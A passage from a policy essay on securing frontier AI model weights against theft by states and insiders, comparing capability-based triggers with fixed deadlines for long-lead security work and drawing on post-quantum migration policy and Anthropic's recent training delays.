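None of these laws sets a date by which weights must withstand a particular kind of attacker. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face no legal penalty.

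### How much warning a trigger gives

Warning time, W, is the time between noticing that a trigger has been reached and an attacker being able to exploit it. A trigger is safe only if

W ≥ Y

where Y is the migration time still remaining when the company notices. As before, Y = L + A, the long-lead work plus activation. A company that has finished the long-lead work needs enough warning only for activation, while a company that has not started needs enough for the whole build.

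The warning time W can easily be zero. Insiders and hostile states already exist, and by the time a company's tests show that a state would badly want a finished model, the weights are already on the company's existing systems. To get any warning, the company has to set the trigger at a weaker capability that models will reach earlier.

Suppose models are expected to reach the weaker capability nine months before the dangerous one. The company tests every three months and needs another month to interpret the results and decide. At worst, it decides four months after models reach the weaker capability. That leaves a W of five months, so a six-month activation finishes a month late. If the company tests every month, W is at least seven months and the activation finishes in time. However, in 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six because the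 shorter interval had led to rushed work.

A multi-year build needs a much earlier trigger. Suppose, for illustration, that a model becomes worth a state's best efforts to steal when it can do 1,000 hours of expert hacking work by itself. The table shows the task length at which the trigger would need to go off, using AISI's two published doubling times and ignoring any delay in noticing that a model has reached it.

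| Work remaining | Y | Trigger if length doubles every 4.7 months | Trigger if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation only | 6 months | 410 hours | 590 hours |
| Three-year build, then activation | 42 months | 2 hours | 26 hours |

The best models could already finish 12-hour tasks in spring 2026. At the faster rate, the trigger for the build was met before then, and at the slower rate it should be met about now. If the dangerous level were 10,000 hours instead, the trigger would have been met in about August 2026 at the faster rate but would not be met until 2029 at the slower one. A company that trusts the slower rate and the higher threshold could therefore reasonably wait, but nobody knows the actual rate or the dangerous level.

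The company also has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its research-automation thresholds, but said this was getting harder to rule out with confidence and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Anthropic has since revised the definition of its automated-research threshold twice and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Capabilities can also appear abruptly, as they did on AISI's hardened network.

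### Delay as a substitute for warning

Anthropic's old promise to postpone dangerous training until the protection was ready created warning time. As long as the company kept that promise, the trigger was safe no matter how slow the security work was, because there would be no dangerous weights to steal. Without the promise, safety depends on W.

Anthropic still uses the method, though. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced in November that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to a release, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) and other reports describe a delay to training. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay,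 and that he might extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that one aim of the delay was to protect model weights better. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues, and is moving over 100 more staff to safety work. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because leading US companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones.

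Because of those gaps, delay can make up for a short activation but not for unfinished long-lead work. Six weeks is long enough to fix software and restrict access to a cluster. A company that waited six months for activation might lose its whole lead over its American rivals, and no company is likely to wait three years for a building while others carry on.

### Dates for building, triggers for activation

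A mixed rule would treat the two parts of Y differently. The company would finish the long-lead work by a fixed date and activate the protection when a capability trigger is met. It would hold back the most dangerous training until activation is complete. The dates below are examples.

| Work | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded buildings, secure chips, staff vetting | fixed date | ready by mid-2029 |
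| Moving weights into enclaves and cutting outside connections | trigger | begin when the dangerous capability may be nine months away |
| Training a model beyond that capability | hold | wait until activation is complete |
| Estimate of Z | scheduled review | every six months, and within 30 days of a surprising result |

A planner can find the fixed date by subtracting A from Z. If a capable attacker might want the weights by the end of 2029 and activation takes six months, the long-lead work has to be ready by mid-2029. A three-year build would have had to start in mid-2026, so a company that starts now is half a year late. It could make up the time by narrowing the project, for example by protecting one site that can run its best model before building a site that can train the next one.

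The review should be able to move the date in either direction, but moving it later should require a published reason. Otherwise a company could postpone the work whenever money was short. The review should also update L, because a delivery date from a chip maker would improve the plan as much as a better forecast of attackers.

Anthropic's recent work shows why the slow items need their own dates. In 2026 it set out to simulate its main systems under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical protection. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that it moved the first phase's deadline from May to September to free people for more immediate hardening, and that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments, tested how much they slowed researchers, listed the controls it would need and begun to introduce them.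 It also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had prioritized other work over the physical controls. This order of work was sensible for a company facing attacks this year, but it delayed the measures that take longest.

### Copying the machinery of post-quantum policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a role similar to that of the migration leads in US agencies and shares the final decision on risk with the chief executive. But this officer answers only within the company. A law could require each developer to name someone who reports its progress on security measures with long lead times to a government body every year, as the NSA's director does for the migration of national security systems.

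Purchase rules could create demand for more secure chips, as the NSA's 2027 rule does for routers. If the largest developers and the government jointly announced that from a given year they would keep frontier weights only on chips with isolated memory and tamper protection, manufacturers would know they had buyers. The government could also write security conditions into its own AI contracts. According to Nevo's essay, the value of those contracts rose almost 1,200 per cent in the year to August 2023, to as much as $4.6 billion. That gives officials some leverage, though probably less than they have over suppliers of classified networks.

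The post-quantum order never defined "transition", and a rule for weights should not repeat that mistake. A standard that requires a strong majority of an unpublished list is hard for an outsider to check. One better definition would use Nevo's proposed government exercises, in which NSA, Cyber Command and CIA teams attack a company using previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insider logins. The long-lead work would count as finished when the teams had tested it and the company had fixed the problems they found. For activation, the company could run a timed drill with an older model, which would also produce the first real measurement of A.

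Congress could impose all of this on American developers. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists five principles that Amodei wants in legislation. One would let regulators block the training or deployment of models that exceed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested giving this power to the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Such a law would restore the old promise and also bind Anthropic's American rivals. It would still be a capability trigger, so companies would also need construction deadlines, or they would reach the threshold with nowhere secure to store the model.

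Some measures depend on particular public bodies. Only legislators can remove the legal limits on vetting and monitoring staff, and Nevo points to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for special rules. The Defense and Energy departments could set conditions for data centres they own. The European Commission could ask for more specific security goals when it next revises its code, but it could not require an American company to build a shielded site in the United States.

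### The case against fixed dates

The most obvious objection is cost. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and a company might never need them. Shaw's approach to post-quantum migration can help weigh this objection by putting a price on each year of delay. Suppose a facility costs $20 billion. At 5 per cent interest, waiting a year saves about $1 billion in financing. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that the year will show the facility to be unnecessary, waiting saves another $2 billion on average, for a total of $3 billion.

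Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the delay leaves the company without strong protection for a year when a capable state is trying to steal its weights. If that protection would have cut the year's chance of theft from 50 to 10 per cent, the delay raises the overall risk of theft by 10 percentage points. Waiting is then worthwhile only if a theft would do less than $30 billion of harm. These figures are invented, except the cost of the facility, which is loosely based on Nevo's estimate. But the example shows why a company and a government can honestly disagree, since the company might lose less than $30 billion from a theft while the public could lose far more if the model helped someone attack hospitals or make a weapon.

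Lost research speed is harder to estimate because Anthropic has not published how its prototype affected productivity. If the restrictions slowed research by 10 per cent, a company would lose about five weeks of progress a year. A theft could wipe out a lead of at least six months over a foreign rival, at least until the company trained a better model. On those figures, the restrictions would be worthwhile if they cut the yearly chance of theft by about 20 percentage points. A company that already faced a low risk of theft would lose more progress than it protected, which is a good reason to activate the restrictions by trigger instead of on a fixed date.

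Any voluntary rule has a serious problem if rivals do not follow it, and Anthropic gave this as its reason for the rewrite. A date in American law would bind all American companies equally but would not bind Chinese ones. This matters less for security than for other safety rules, because protecting the weights also stops foreign competitors from catching up by theft. Still, an American company that had to spend heavily on security while its foreign rivals spent nothing would have less money for research.

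Dates can also be wrong. The US government moved up its post-quantum deadline for priority systems by about five years, and a 2029 date for weights could be too late by a similar margin or too early by a decade. A state could also use a published date to work out how long it has left to steal the weights. The regular review limits the harm from a wrong date, and keeping site-by-site schedules secret would limit what a state can learn. Neither helps if the draft SL5 standard changes after construction starts, as drafts often do. A company can reduce that risk by starting with the features least likely to change, such as shielding and limits on outbound data, and by leaving room in the building for later additions.
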